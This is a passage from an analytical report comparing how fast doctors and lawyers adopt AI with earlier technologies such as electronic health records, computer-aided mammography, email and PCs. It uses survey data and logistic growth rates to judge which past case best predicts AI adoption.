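The law excluded psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals from the payments (American Hospital Association, 2016), so Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha could use them as a comparison group. Their study covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before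 the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly gain went from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

Adoption at ineligible hospitals sped up by 3.2 points a year without any payments, perhaps because the software had improved. Subtracting that from the speedup of 11 points a year at eligible hospitals leaves about eight points a year as the estimated effect of the law. This assumes that adoption would otherwise have sped up equally in both groups, which is doubtful because eligible hospitals were already adopting faster and were further along the S-curve. But a logistic curve that gains 3.2 points a year at about 12% adoption gains at most 7.6 points a year, at its midpoint, so natural acceleration can explain less than half of the rise from 3.2 to 14.2 points a year. The study is good evidence that the law worked, though it cannot separate the effect of the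 payments from that of the threat of penalties.

The government paid these hospitals about $21 billion. An extra eight percentage points of adoption a year for five years adds up to about 40% of eligible hospitals, or 1,700, so each additional adoption by 2015 cost roughly $12 million. Some of those hospitals would have bought a system a few years later without the money. Adler-Milstein said in 2017 that it might not feel like money well spent yet, given the many problems with the records, but expected it would in a decade.

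One problem with electronic records was the demand on doctors' time. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues, 2016), observers followed 57 doctors for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of the office day with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. Paper charts also took time, and the study had no comparison group using paper, so it does not show how much of the burden was new. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite other research that associates electronic records with heavier workloads, more medication errors and patients' doubts that their doctor was paying attention.

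Lawyers had gone through a milder version of this when they took over typing from their secretaries. They could put off the change for years by dictating, but a hospital that wanted HITECH payments needed its doctors to enter orders in the system. The payments therefore quickly led to both broad and deep use, among people who had not chosen the system and often disliked it.

### Computer-aided mammography

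Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist first reads the images without the software, then looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The FDA approved the first system in 1998.

Early results were encouraging. *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) covered 12,860 mammograms that radiologists read first without the software's marks and then with them. The marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, and the share of women called back from 6.5% to 7.7%. One weakness of this design is that radiologists who know the marks are coming may read less carefully the first time.

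By 2002 Medicare was paying extra for mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD). By 2008, ten years after its approval, radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Predictive coding had reached only 19% of lawyers ten years after Judge Peck approved it. The gap is very wide, although the first figure is a share of examinations and the second is a share of professionals.

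The first large study of CAD in ordinary use appeared when CAD was already common. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologist correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so radiologists called back 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women screened. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologist caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that change could easily have been due to chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

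*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers a later period, which helps address the possible objection that the earlier radiologists were new to CAD and still working with film. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

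Lehman and colleagues did not randomly assign mammograms to be read with or without computer-aided detection (CAD), so the facilities that used it might have had weaker radiologists. But the study also looked at radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, and they caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Perhaps they relied on the software to find cancers they would otherwise have looked for themselves.

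False alarms are probably a large part of the explanation. Suppose the software puts two false marks on each woman's images, and four women in 1,000 have a cancer it can find. The radiologist then sees 2,000 false marks for every four women with a true one. After dismissing hundreds of marks in a row, a radiologist will sometimes dismiss a real cancer, but taking every mark seriously means calling back many healthy women.

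The software was more useful where it could replace a second reader. In England two people normally read each mammogram. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with about 31,000 women, in which one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. CAD could therefore have saved the health service a reader's time, though with slightly more callbacks. American radiologists usually read alone, so CAD added to their work, and insurers paid more for a result that was no better.

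Reimbursement was probably the main reason CAD spread, though nobody has a comparison group as good as the one for HITECH. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, since a radiologist who missed a cancer would not have wanted to tell a jury that the software was switched off. Both motives encourage use whether or not the tool finds cancers. A law firm usually buys AI with its own money, which gives it some reason to drop a product that doesn't help. Applying CAD's growth rate to legal AI would therefore assume an outside payer that law doesn't have. CAD also shows that near-universal use by trained, licensed people is poor evidence that a tool works.

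### How many doctors use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA) has surveyed doctors about AI three times, and reported that 38% used it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 81% in early 2026. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* describes the last figure as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices.

The 81% figure overstates use. According to the full results in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), it combines the 72% who used AI for at least one listed task with the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered. The 66% for 2024 likewise combines 48% who used it and 18% who were unsure. Use therefore went from 38% to 48% in 2024 and then to 72%, with most of the growth after 2024. Lawyers' use also seems to have risen fastest in 2025.

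Even these figures are not strictly comparable. The AMA added an "unsure" answer in 2024. In 2026 it lengthened its list of tasks from 15 to 17, which gave doctors more chances to count as users. It also included people who had not finished the 2026 questionnaire, so 1,692 doctors took part but only 1,342 answered the question about use. Participation was voluntary, as in the surveys of lawyers. The AMA asked about all kinds of AI, so some doctors counted as users may have used only an older image-reading program.

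Doctors used AI for an average of 1.1 tasks in 2023 and 2.3 in 2026. Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, gives the 2023 figures for most of the individual tasks.

| Task | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% | Henry; AMA |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% | Henry; AMA |
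| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% | Henry; AMA |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% | Henry; AMA |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% | Henry; AMA |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% | Henry; AMA |

Doctors' use of AI to summarize research grew more than sixfold in under three years, while their use of it to help with diagnosis grew by about half. In 2023 more doctors used AI for diagnosis than for research summaries. Generative AI caused this change because it is good at condensing and producing text, and doctors can check a summary against the original or a draft note against their fresh memory of the visit, whereas a wrong diagnosis can be much harder to spot.

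Research summaries and diagnostic help overlap more than they appear to in the table. A doctor who asks a chatbot for research on fever with a certain rash may be looking for a diagnosis, but would probably tick the box for summaries. Doctors may also expect the gap in use to narrow. Among those who considered diagnostic help relevant to their practice, 45% were using it or expected to do so by the end of 2026.

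In these surveys, about three-quarters of both doctors and lawyers had used AI for work by early 2026, mainly to read and write, although the AMA did not ask how often. As with law firms, a hospital's buying an AI tool does not mean that its doctors use it. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and public services about why professionals use or ignore the tools available to them. One clinician said colleagues were sceptical at first but began experimenting after their hospital launched a secure language model. Only six interviewees were from medicine and two from law, so the study is more useful for identifying reasons than for estimating how common they are.

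### Approval, liability and payment

Device regulation is one reason doctors use AI more for paperwork than for diagnosis. A program that examines X-rays for signs of disease is a medical device, and its maker normally needs FDA permission to sell it. This requirement doesn't cover programs that draft visit notes, and since 2016 federal law has also exempted some software that advises doctors, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Companies can therefore sell summarizing and note-taking tools without the delay and expense of FDA review. Mansi and colleagues add that the FDA will not approve fully adaptive tools, which keep changing in response to their users, because a test before sale would not show how they will behave later.

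Malpractice law affects doctors whether or not the tools they use are approved. A doctor owes each patient care that meets professional standards, and an injured patient can sue if the care fell short. Mansi and colleagues showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommended drugs and doses. Many of the doctors' questions were about responsibility, such as how following or rejecting the recommendation would look afterwards. They said they would avoid using the tool's output when the answer was unclear. Because they were reacting to a mock-up, they might act differently under pressure on a real ward.

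Liability was also the main concern in the AMA's larger survey. When doctors ranked seven regulatory actions that would make them trust and adopt AI, 31% put clear liability rules first, more than chose any other. Doctors worry about liability partly because there are so few cases to learn from. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said that courts had not worked out who is liable when AI is involved, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Lawyers had similar worries about email in the 1990s, years before anyone could point to a real loss. But the danger to a patient from a wrong dose is far more serious, so doctors have better reason to wait.

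Uncertain liability does not seem to have kept doctors away from AI altogether, but it gives them a reason to choose tasks in which they remain the author. Lawyers also mostly use AI for such tasks.

Insurance payment matters less for note-writing tools than for diagnostic ones. American insurers pay for medical services by code, and a practice can bill for a new kind of test only if a code exists and the insurer accepts it. A note-writing tool needs no code because the doctor bills for the visit as usual and may save time. If a diagnostic program has no code, the practice has to bear the expense. Even having a code doesn't guarantee rapid uptake. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched a national database of bills from 2018 to mid-2023. Only two types of AI device, one for heart disease and one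 for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. That count misses devices that hospitals used without billing separately, but it makes CAD's rapid uptake look like an exception rather than the normal result of offering payment.

### AI that deals with patients directly

Laws on who may practise medicine apply when software advises patients without a doctor, much as the rules on unauthorized practice apply to self-help legal software. One of the newer laws, California's Assembly Bill 489, was signed in October 2025. According to *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), it bars companies from using words or design features that imply that an AI system's care comes from a licensed professional, and lets state licensing boards investigate and penalize violations. The law restricts how a chatbot presents itself, so a company could probably comply by renaming "Dr. AI" without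 changing its answers.

Liability may have a larger effect on the answers chatbots give. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. They gave a random half of some doctors' patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it discussed antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients who were offered it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a base of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23%. Only 17% of them used it, so the effect on users was several times larger.

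Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of lawsuits, since recommending the wrong drug is riskier for a company than recommending an unnecessary test. Doctors in many countries overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the warnings may have been good advice. The experiment could not show whether patients were better off.

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI act in a doctor's place. On January 6, 2026, the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose system renews prescriptions online. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made the agreement under a programme that can relax state rules for companies testing AI. A patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system cannot issue new prescriptions, change a treatment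 or renew controlled drugs.

The plan phases out routine review by doctors. They review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone, except that it refers difficult cases to a clinician. About three months after the launch, a doctor or other licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This was still true in July, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported on the programme.

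In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company later claimed 97% agreement and no harm to patients. For a second company, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement before doctors stop checking requests in advance. By that standard, 91% is low. But state officials told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the disagreements may be ordinary differences of opinion.

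Independent checking has only begun. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's data, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites an October investigation published by the Utah radio station KUER. In 13 of the renewals reviewed so far, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. For most of that period a licensed practitioner had to authorize every request, so these figures do not show how many renewals the system would complete on its own.

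Doctors mainly object that the system could miss important information about a patient. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a letter to the state's medical board that a doctor may notice during a renewal that a patient's condition has changed. Some drugs on Doctronic's list require regular blood tests. According to an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as summarized by Nonalgorithmic, public documents do not show that the system can read test results or doctors' notes. Responsibility for a mistake is also unclear, according to the article, because the developer, a contracted doctor, the pharmacy and the state all have a part in the renewal. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, so a patient might still struggle to collect.

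The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had not been consulted, asked the state in April to halt the programme, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but did not suspend the agreement. In North Carolina, the State Bar itself could hold up LegalZoom for years, but Utah's doctors had no such power because officials outside the profession could waive the rules.

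Medical AI faces a second obstacle that legal software does not, which is federal law. The FDA could classify Doctronic's system as a medical device, but it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services outright.

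*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah had four such pilots and that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. One of the new projects lets AI write first-time prescriptions for acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that a doctor still has to review every case.

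## Which past technology best predicts the pace of AI adoption

No past technology matches the pace of every kind of AI use. Email spread through small law firms more slowly than AI use has grown in any recent survey of the legal profession, and slightly more slowly than it has grown among doctors. Internet access spread through large law firms about as fast as larger firms are now installing AI, but faster than most other measures of AI adoption have grown. A forecast therefore depends heavily on which of these cases it uses.

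### Growth rates side by side

The growth rate k is the yearly rise in the log-odds of adoption. In the American Bar Association surveys reported by LawNext, 59% of small-firm lawyers used PCs in 1990, and 87% of solo and small-firm lawyers did in 1995. The log-odds rose from ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36 to ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90, an increase of 1.54 in five years, so k is 0.31. At that rate, adoption takes 14 years to go from 10% to 90%, which is a rise of 4.39 in the log-odds.

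The same steps give the other rates in the table. The first five rows are past tools and the last five are AI.

| Tool and users | Change in share | Rise in log-odds | Years between surveys | k | Years from 10% to 90% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, lawyers | 12% to 19.2% | 0.56 | 4 | 0.14 | 32 | eDiscovery Today |
| PCs, small-firm lawyers | 59% to 87% | 1.54 | 5 | 0.31 | 14 | LawNext |
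| Email, small-firm lawyers | 3% to 23% | 2.27 | 5 | 0.45 | 9.7 | LawNext |
| Computers on desks, large-firm lawyers | 7% to 88% | 4.58 | 9 | 0.51 | 8.6 | Shiels |
| Internet access, large firms | 5% to 77% | 4.15 | 3 | 1.38 | 3.2 | Shiels |
| AI for at least one task, doctors | 38% to 72% | 1.43 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 7.7 | AMA |
| AI made for legal work, firms | 21% to 34% | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 | 6.6 | 8am |
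| AI three or more times a week, law-firm lawyers | 27% to 47% | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 5.0 | Law360 |
| AI fully implemented, firms with 20 or more lawyers | 11% to 28% | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 | 3.8 | Blake |
| General-purpose AI, legal professionals | 31% to 69% | 1.60 | 1 | 1.60 | 2.7 | 8am |

The table uses 72% for doctors rather than the AMA's headline figure of 81%, which includes doctors who were unsure what AI their practice offered. With 81%, k would be 0.78 and adoption would rise from 10% to 90% in under six years.

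8am writes that lawyers' workplaces have taken up generative AI "faster than any technology that preceded them", but the spread of internet access at large firms contradicts this. The share offering it rose from 14% in 1993 to 58% in 1994, a k of 2.1. According to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), 8am's report also contrasts the three years AI took to reach most lawyers with the "decades" it says earlier tools needed. But on the curve through the two surveys, half of small-firm lawyers were using a PC by about 1989, eight years after IBM's went on sale.

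### Testing the past cases on AI

This test applies an earlier tool's growth rate to the first AI survey in each pair and compares the forecast with the second survey. For example, a starting share of 31% has log-odds of −0.80. Email's growth rate adds 0.45 in a year, which brings the log-odds to −0.35, or a share of 41%. The 8am survey found 69%. The next table repeats the test for all five AI measures, using a slow, a medium and a fast precedent.

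| AI measure | First survey | Forecast from predictive coding | Forecast from email | Forecast from large-firm internet access | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals, general-purpose AI | 31% | 34% | 41% | 64% | 69% |
| Law-firm lawyers, three or more times a week | 27% | 30% | 37% | 60% | 47% |
| Firms with 20 or more lawyers, full implementation | 11% | 12% | 16% | 33% | 28% |
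| Firms, AI made for legal work | 21% | 23% | 29% | 51% | 34% |
| Doctors, at least one task (2.5 years ahead) | 38% | 46% | 66% | 95% | 72% |

Forecasts based on email's rate were too low in all five cases, by 5 to 28 percentage points. Forecasts based on the rate for large-firm internet access were too high in four cases and slightly too low in the other. A range between the two forecasts would therefore have contained the result in four of the five cases, though the range was often wide. The jump in the 8am survey exceeded every forecast based on the past cases in the table.

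AI's own early trend would have predicted the jump little better than predictive coding, the slowest precedent. In the 8am surveys, use rose from 27% to 31% in the year before the jump, a k of 0.19. At that rate, use would have reached 35% the following year, half the actual survey result. Predictive coding's rate gives 34%, while the rates for email and large-firm internet access both come closer to the result.

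Cost probably explains part of email's slow pace. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, point out that using a PC required expensive hardware and getting online required a modem and an internet subscription, while anyone can use ChatGPT for free. A lawyer in 1992 also needed correspondents who had email. By 2023 lawyers already had computers and internet connections, so predicting AI's pace from email's assumes obstacles that earlier tools had removed.

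A closer precedent may be the online services that employees brought into their companies in the early 2010s. The same working paper quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, who calls the parallel with AI almost exact. He says frustrated office workers signed up for Box in a web browser, and their IT departments often found out later. Levie may be partial to the example because it involves his own company, and there is no data series on lawyers' use of such services from which to calculate k.

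Two technologies can spread at similar speeds for different reasons. Among hospitals eligible for federal money, adoption of electronic records rose by an average of 14.2 percentage points a year after payments began. A logistic curve with growth rate k never rises by more than k/4 a year, so k must have been at least 0.57, which is also the rate for doctors' use of AI. But the government has offered no such money for the AI tools doctors use to summarize research, so a forecaster who chose electronic records for their speed would have got the right number by luck.

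Forecasts based on different precedents differ more the further ahead they go. If half of American lawyers were using AI regularly at the start of 2026, and use then spread as fast as internet access did at large firms, 90% would be using it regularly by the second half of 2027. At the pace of email, that would happen in late 2030, at the pace of small-firm PCs in early 2033, and at the pace of predictive coding in about 2041.

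### How far to trust two surveys

Sampling error is the smallest problem. With about 1,300 respondents, a result of 69% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the previous 8am survey was equally large, sampling error alone would put k between 1.4 and 1.8.

A change in who answers the survey can distort k much more. If the 31% was five points too low and the 69% was ten points too high, the true k was 0.94 instead of 1.60, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes nearly five years instead of less than three. Averaged over the two years from 27% to 69%, k is 0.90, close to the 0.87 from Law360's survey. A rate of about 0.9 is therefore more believable for individual lawyers than 1.6.

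The figures for full implementation by firms have a different flaw. Best Lawyers' *Best Law Firms Announces 2027 U.S. Rankings* (2026) says that implementation more than doubled, from the 11% that Blake reports for the previous year. But Best Law Firms' *Clients Want the AI Future Now. Are Firms Dragging Their Feet?*, an article about the previous survey, puts the share at 14% for firms with 20 to 150 lawyers and about a quarter for larger ones, so those groups together can't average 11%. The 11% may include firms with fewer than 20 lawyers, of which only 6% had fully implemented AI. With a starting point of at least 14%, k is at most 0.87, and implementation no more than doubled. The sample also grew, from nearly 5,000 firms to 5,753.

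A change in the survey question can have the same effect. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that 10% of American employers used AI to produce goods or services in October 2025. The Census Bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, and the share was 17% the next month and 24% by October 2026. Joining the two series would give a k of 1.04 for that year, but k is about 0.5 within each series.

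Old surveys have similar faults, but these affect k less when the surveys are further apart. The errors imagined above for the 8am surveys change k by 0.66 because the surveys were only a year apart. Over five years, they would change it by 0.13. Errors in low percentages still matter, because small differences near zero mean large differences in log-odds. If 5% of small-firm lawyers used email in 1990 instead of 3%, email's k falls from 0.45 to 0.35, and if only 2% did, it rises to 0.54. The two surveys may also have covered different groups, so email's k could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55, still well below 0.9.

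### AI, the PC and the internet at work

The best regular series on AI at work, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), covers the whole American workforce through a quarterly survey of employed people aged 18 to 64. The share who used generative AI for their jobs fell from 33.3% in August 2024 to 31.0% in November, then rose in every survey to reach 45.2% in May 2026. Over the full 21 months, the log-odds rose by 0.50, so k is 0.29 a year and the rise from 10% to 90% would take 15 years. Measured from the November low, k is 0.40 and the rise would take 11 years.

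Computers spread through the workforce much more slowly. Esposito and Zhang report that 25% of employed adults used one at work in 1984, 37% in 1989 and 46% in 1993, which gives a k of 0.10. Internet use rose from 16% in 1997 to 26% in 2000 and 42% in 2001, and was still 42% in 2003. Its k is 0.33 from 1997 to 2001, or 0.22 from 1997 to 2003. On these figures, AI is spreading nearly three times as fast as computers did and about as fast as the internet.

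These rates assume that every worker could eventually adopt each technology, although many rarely sit at a desk. With a ceiling of 60% for both technologies, k rises to 0.17 for the PC and 0.51 for AI, but AI still spreads about three times as fast. The gap is wider when the two are compared at similar levels of use. The PC took four years to go from 37% to 46% of workers, while AI went from 37% to 45% in nine months.

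Bick, Blandin and Deming concluded in a working paper revised in February 2025 that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. They compared the 25% of workers who used computers in 1984, three years after the IBM PC, with the roughly 26% who used AI in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT. But in the version published in a journal in 2026, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they say that AI spread faster than the PC.

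The estimates for late 2024 rose between the working paper and the published version. The share of workers who had used AI for their jobs in the previous week went from 23% to 27%, and the share of adults who used AI for any purpose went from 39% to 45%. The tracker now gives 33% and 31% for the two surveys that the working paper combined into 26%. The revision strengthens the case that AI is spreading faster than the PC did, but it also shows that estimates for the same months can change by several percentage points.

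Mixing the old and new estimates exaggerates growth. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), a study of European workers, cites in its introduction a rise in American use from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. The first figure comes from the working paper and the second from later research. Together they imply a k of about 0.57, compared with about 0.35 from the tracker's own figures for the same period.

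Other surveys differ on whether AI use at work is rising at all. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three. The tracker and Gallup show use rising towards 50%, but a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows it falling, which would make k negative. Since two of the three show a rise, they are reasonable evidence of growth, but not of an exact rate.

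Another way to forecast is to start with how fast the whole workforce is adopting AI and estimate how much faster lawyers usually adopt technology. Small-firm lawyers' use of PCs grew about three times as fast as the workforce's (0.31 against 0.10), and frequent AI use by law-firm lawyers has also grown about three times as fast as workers' use of AI (0.87 against 0.29). Lawyers were probably faster because nearly all of them do desk work. But small-firm lawyers' use of email grew only about 1.4 to 2 times as fast as workers' use of the internet, so the multiple of three isn't dependable.

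### When the clock starts

Many comparisons count the years since a technology began, but its beginning can be dated in several ways. Esposito and Zhang distinguish a laboratory breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass-market standard. For the PC, these were the microprocessor in 1971, the first home computers in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they choose AlexNet, an image-recognition program, in 2012; GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019; and ChatGPT in 2022.

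| Starting point | Years until 46% of workers used a PC | Years until 45% of workers used generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 | 13.5 |
| First usable product | 16 | 7.3 |
| Mass-market standard | 12 | 3.5 |

AI looks 1.6 times as fast as the PC when measured from the breakthrough and 3.4 times as fast when measured from the mass-market product. But the difference is eight and a half to nine years in every row, because both technologies took about ten years to go from breakthrough to mass market. The choice of stage therefore has little effect on the difference in years, as long as the forecaster uses the same stage for both technologies.

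Comparing technologies from different stages of their development can give very different answers. Counting the PC from 1977 and AI from ChatGPT makes AI twelve and a half years faster than the PC, while counting the PC from 1981 and AI from AlexNet makes it a year and a half slower. This mistake is easy to make in the legal market because some lawyers were using predictive coding, also a form of AI, ten years before ChatGPT. Progress looks slow if ChatGPT is treated as the latest stage of legal AI and measured from 2012, but very fast if it is treated as a new product and measured from 2022.

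The growth rate can be calculated from two surveys and the time between them, without a start date. A forecast that begins from a known level of use doesn't need a start date either. But a forecaster in early 2023 had no survey of lawyers and had to guess when AI would reach half of them. Near the midpoint of the curve, a guess that is off by a year changes the forecast by 11 percentage points at email's growth rate and by 33 points at the rate in the latest 8am survey. This makes fast technologies harder to forecast, even when the forecaster has chosen the right growth rate.

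### Who counts and how much they use it

Which firms are counted can matter as much as which past technology is used for comparison. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, full implementation of AI rose from 23% to 56% in a year, according to Blake. That is a logistic growth rate (k) of 1.45 per year, compared with 1.15 or less for all firms with 20 or more lawyers.

Use varies even more between countries. In a face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024, Henseke found that 12% used generative AI for work, and national figures ranged from under 3% to about 25%. Henseke also cites British surveys in which the share of workers using AI software rose from 15% to 24% in nine months. This gives a k of 0.78, far above the American rate, though the survey question differed and the period was earlier.

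*Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) argues that comparing two technologies a fixed number of years after launch can also make a difference in adoption speed look like a difference in inequality. Watanabe instead matched each country's AI use in 2025 to the year when its internet use was at a similar level. In the 16 European countries with a match, the median gap in use between people with high and low education was 29 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet. Most of the countries without a match had taken up the internet early, so the result may not hold for countries like Germany or Sweden. In the United States, Bick and colleagues found that early AI users were similar in education to early PC users. If Watanabe's result applies more widely, lawyers may have a smaller lead over the general public in using AI than they had in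 using the internet.

Within a single profession, AI spreads at different rates for different tasks. In the AMA's surveys, the share of doctors using AI to summarize research and standards of care rose from 6% in 2023 to 39% in 2026, a logistic growth rate (k) of 0.92 per year. The share using it to help with diagnosis rose from 11% to 17%, a k of 0.20. At those rates, use for summaries would grow from 10% to 90% of doctors in about five years, and use for diagnosis would take about 22.

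Measuring adoption by work hours gives a much later forecast than measuring it by workers, even though both shares are growing at similar rates. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which reports more of the tracker's results, the share of American work hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% between mid-2024 and mid-2026. That is a k of about 0.26, close to the 0.29 for the share of workers who use AI at all, but the share of hours started much lower. At these rates, half of workers would use AI by early 2027, but they would not use it in half of all work hours until about 2036. The share of hours that workers reported saving rose only from 1.6% to 2.2%.

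Most of the extra hours came from new users. Dividing the hours by the share of workers who had used AI in the previous week suggests that those workers spent about 15% of their work time using it in 2024 and 16% in 2026. This assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks, but there is little sign that the typical user is quickly becoming more reliant on AI.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five detailed occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one out of six. AI use has not reached 70% for any single task. The paper also finds that people with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, perhaps because learning it takes effort once and new uses are then easy to add. If so, use could deepen faster as people gain experience, and a forecast based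 on the present growth rate would be too low. But experienced users may also simply be people whose work suits AI.

### The tools that lawyers did not adopt

Four of the five past tools in the first table became ordinary parts of legal practice, and the fifth, predictive coding, became routine only among specialists. The table leaves out products that hardly anyone bought because surveys seldom measured them.

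LawNext's chronology includes an "electronic jury" that a Californian company called General Robotics offered in 1983 to settle disputes by computer, and a program from the same year that read Westlaw results aloud to blind lawyers. The legal expert systems of the 1980s are a more serious omission from the list of precedents. These programs stored legal rules written by specialists and applied them to the facts of a case, which is closer to what lawyers now ask of AI than anything a word processor did. They attracted much research but never entered general practice. A forecaster who had chosen them as the precedent for ChatGPT would have predicted very little use.

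Leaving out failures matters most early in adoption. A new tool used by 3% of lawyers would reach 23% five years later if it grew at email's rate. But if half of the tools that reach 3% never spread further, the average outcome is 13%, and no individual tool ends up near that figure. A sensible forecast for such a tool would estimate the chance that it keeps spreading and, separately, how fast it would spread if it did.

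By 2024, about 30% of lawyers were using AI, so complete failure had become much less likely and successful tools were a fairer comparison than failed ones. A tool can still stall after a promising start, as predictive coding did at less than 20% of ordinary lawyers. Surveys show that general use of AI in law is already far higher, which makes a similar stall implausible. But some specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, are still at the levels where earlier tools stalled.

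### Which case fits which use

The ranking below takes into account speed in the tests above, who decides to adopt, who pays, and how easily a user can check the results. The last three are matters of judgement. Where the best match on those three grew at a different speed from AI, the table shows how to adjust for the difference.

| Kind of AI use | Recent k for AI | Best fit | Second | Poor fit |
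|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers choosing to use a chatbot | About 0.9 | Email (0.45), as a lower limit | Large-firm internet access (1.38), as an upper limit | Predictive coding (0.14) |
| Law firms installing AI | 0.66 to 1.45 | Large-firm internet access (1.38), too fast for small firms | Computers on large-firm lawyers' desks (0.51) | Predictive coding (0.14) |
| Doctors using AI for any task | 0.57 | Email (0.45), slightly too slow | Electronic records (at least 0.57), which had government payments | Computer-aided mammography, which Medicare paid for |
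| Specialized work where errors are hard to spot | 0.20 for help with diagnosis | Predictive coding (0.14) | Research databases, with no reliable k | Large-firm internet access (1.38) |
| Any AI use across the American workforce | 0.29 | Internet at work (0.22 to 0.33) | PCs at work (0.10), too slow | Large-firm internet access (1.38) |
| Share of work done with AI | 0.26 for American work hours | Research databases, which many lawyers could use but few used often | Predictive coding, for specialists' share of cases | Any survey that counts firms |
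| The public asking chatbots about the law | No comparable surveys | Self-help software, for the legal obstacles but not the speed | None with usable figures | Tools sold only to lawyers |

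## Whether AI will change professional work more than earlier tools did

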